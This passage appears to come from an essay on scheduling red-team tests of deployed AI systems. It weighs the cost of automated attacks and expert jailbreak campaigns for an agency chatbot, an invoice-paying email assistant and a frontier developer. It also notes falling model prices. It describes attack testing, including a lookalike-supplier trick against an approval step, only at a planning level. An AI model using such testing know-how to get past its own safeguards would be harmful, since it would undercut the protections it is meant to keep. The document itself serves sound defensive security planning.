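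Human campaigns are harder to justify for this agency. If a short one costs $5,000 and finds 40% of the novel flaws, the formula gives an interval of 102 days. But the formula assumes that a flaw stays until somebody finds it. Hosted models change, and a flaw might disappear by itself after half a year on average. At 1.6 new flaws a year, about 0.8 would then be open at any time. A campaign would find 0.32 of them and save perhaps another half-year of exposure for each, worth $3,200 in total, so the agency would lose money on every campaign. It should pay an expert to test the chatbot once before launch and again if the chatbot gains access to bookings, and give the public an address for reporting problems.

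Suppose the company with the email assistant now lets it pay invoices, which raises *h* from $1 million to $4 million. Every best interval halves, so the automated attacks should run about every eight days and the human campaigns about every 44. The yearly total doubles to $950,000. The company could instead cap daily payments and require an employee to approve each new payee. If these limits brought *h* back to $1 million, they would save about $475,000 a year, probably far more than the employees' time would cost.

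With the limits in place, the company can return to the schedule in the table. It replaces its model about every 13 weeks, close to the 87 days the formula gives for human campaigns, so it can run one campaign for each new model. If a replacement is late, the four-month limit applies, and the company should choose the date at random. It should run a separate campaign on the connection to payments before that connection goes live. Testers should also attack the approval step, for example with a supplier's name that differs from a real one by one letter.

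The formula is much less useful for a frontier developer. Suppose four serious flaws appear in a model's safeguards each year, and a $500,000 expert campaign has an even chance of finding each one. If an open flaw costs society $10 million a year, the best interval between campaigns is 33 days. If it costs $1 billion, the best interval is 3.3 days, which is shorter than the campaign would take. Reasonable people could disagree a hundredfold about the risk of a biological attack. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that take time and sometimes miss flaws, but it can't determine what a disaster would cost.

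A developer in this position should attack its deployed models continuously with automated methods. Before each release and after each change to the filters, it should also have experts measure how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Between releases, it could rotate small teams so that someone new is always testing, and keep a bounty open throughout. This schedule rests mostly on judgement, although the large differences between successive model versions support testing at each release. Because its changes also affect every company that rents the model, the developer should announce them in advance and keep the old version available for a few weeks, so that customers can compare the two with their own test suites.

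### Cheaper models

The cost of automated attacks depends partly on model prices, which are falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is about 75-fold a year at first and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gave a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. Neither study measured the cost of finding a jailbreak, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

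If the price of a $2,000 automated run fell 13-fold, the best interval would shrink from 17 days to about five days. But if half of that $2,000 pays for staff who set up the attack and check the results, the interval would fall only to about 12 days.

Cheaper models help attackers too. If cheaper attacks made an open flaw four times as costly, the company would need human campaigns twice as often. Human testers don't get cheaper along with models, so the yearly cost of these campaigns would double from about $335,000 to $670,000. The company can limit this increase by automating each technique that human testers discover as soon as possible. It should also spend part of what it saves on model fees on a stronger attacking model, since attackers will be able to afford one too.
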